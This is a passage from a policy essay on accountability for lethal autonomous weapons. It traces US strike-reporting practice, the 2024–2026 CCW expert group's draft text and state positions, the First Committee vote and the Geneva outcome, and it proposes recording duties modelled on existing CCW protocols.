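The objection is weakest for rules of use. Enemies know that the laws of war protect hospitals and could hide in one, yet governments do not keep those laws secret. In May 2013 the Obama administration published a summary of its policy on strikes outside active war zones, which required "near certainty" that no civilians would be hurt. It released a fuller text in 2016 after the American Civil Liberties Union sued. The standard gave critics a test for each strike, although they often lacked the facts to apply it.

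Strike reports would supply those facts, and they come closest to giving reasons for a particular death. Governments have published much less. In July 2016 the Obama administration said that 473 strikes outside areas of active hostilities between 2009 and 2015 had killed between 64 and 116 non-combatants. Outside groups estimated several times as many. The government did not list the strikes, so nobody could compare its totals with the names of the dead. It then promised annual figures, but President Trump ended that requirement in 2019. A president can revoke a predecessor's order, which is a good reason to put any duty to report in a statute.

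### What the draft treaty text requires

In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed eleven guiding principles. Under one of them, people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". This stops a government from blaming the weapon, but does not specify which person must answer for the killing.

The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible international instrument. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft from that December, repeats the principle and adds detail. Under the draft, states must ensure individual accountability, including by keeping the weapons within a responsible chain of human command. They should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of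 attacks, and make sure a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission by learning in the field. These limits would help an army meet the tracking and tracing conditions.

The draft also requires "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate and report possible violations of the laws of war. But it does not require a state to explain an attack to its public or to the victims' families, and an internal report might never leave the defence ministry. A death that looked like a lawful accident, such as the farmer's, might not need a report.

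Even these provisions were contentious when the experts met for the last time, from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the talks, records a dispute about whether weapons should be "traceable". Mexico thought this would support accountability. Britain replied that the term generally means being able to reconstruct the data and logic behind a system's output, not tracing a weapon back to an accountable decision maker, so it preferred "explainability". On Britain's reading, a weapon could be fully traceable even if nobody had to answer for its use.

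Ukraine argued that the duty to investigate was not solely a state's internal affair, and Peru was willing to drop the word "internal". But the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told delegates on 3 September that he had cut one of the last paragraphs to its essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters", according to the UN transcript. Before the group adopted its report, Turkey stated for the record that the text created no new legal obligations and should not be read as requiring anyone to share source code or training data, according to another UN transcript.

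The experts adopted the final version by consensus on 4 September. The text was not yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement the next day, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In den Bosch summarised it the following week, according to the UN's transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said it contained measures on responsibility and accountability, and a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and likely effects. He mentioned no duty to explain attacks publicly. The governments had been trimming the accountability provisions until the day before adoption, so they are unlikely to have added such a duty at the end.

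### The vote and the Geneva conference

In October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, called for negotiations on an instrument. It voted 163 to five, with the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea against, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). The Assembly can recommend negotiations but cannot force any state to join them. The convention's 128 parties, which met in Geneva in November, decide by consensus, so one government can block what all the others want.

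The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding treaty with stricter limits than the experts had drafted. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and allowing the rest to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. That would exclude a civilian bus, which may carry soldiers in the morning and schoolchildren by the afternoon. Under these rules an autonomous weapon could not lawfully target the farmer, so a person would have to make any decision to target him. His family could ask that person for reasons, though the ban would not by itself make the person reply.

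Many states also want a treaty. The international campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) reported that by August more than 70 states, including 66 parties to the convention, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed such negotiations before the conference, WFTV reported. Austria had warned in September that another mandate only to discuss the subject would not resolve the remaining disagreements.

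Russia told the same September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It said that the laws of war already apply in full, that autonomous weapons could help armies comply with them, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. The second claim may be right if the weapons are accurate. But if each government decides for itself what human control means and whether it has exercised that control, outsiders have no agreed standard for judging its conduct.

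The American position was less openly hostile. On 3 September the US delegate called the draft a robust enough basis for further work and said he mainly wanted to separate existing law from anything new. The request is fair, because a badly worded text could seem to bind states to treaties they never joined. Negotiators could meet it by marking which duties are new. Yet the United States voted against the October resolution, and it and Russia opposed a binding agreement in Geneva, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

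The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years, after some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". The expert group will also recommend the instrument's legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol, Anews reported. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Deutschlandfunk's *UNO-Gespräche über autonome Waffen enden ohne verbindliche Zusage* (2026) attributed the weak result to Russian resistance and reported that about 100 states had supported binding rules.

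Those states could model a duty to explain on two of the same convention's existing protocols. The 1996 protocol on mines requires armies to record where they lay them. The 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war requires them to record the munitions they use, as far as practicable, and to share that information after the fighting with whoever controls the area, subject to their legitimate security interests. The United States has joined both. A new protocol could require a state to record each attack by an autonomous weapon and the name of the commander who authorised the deployment, and to give the victims' side the findings of any investigation after the war.
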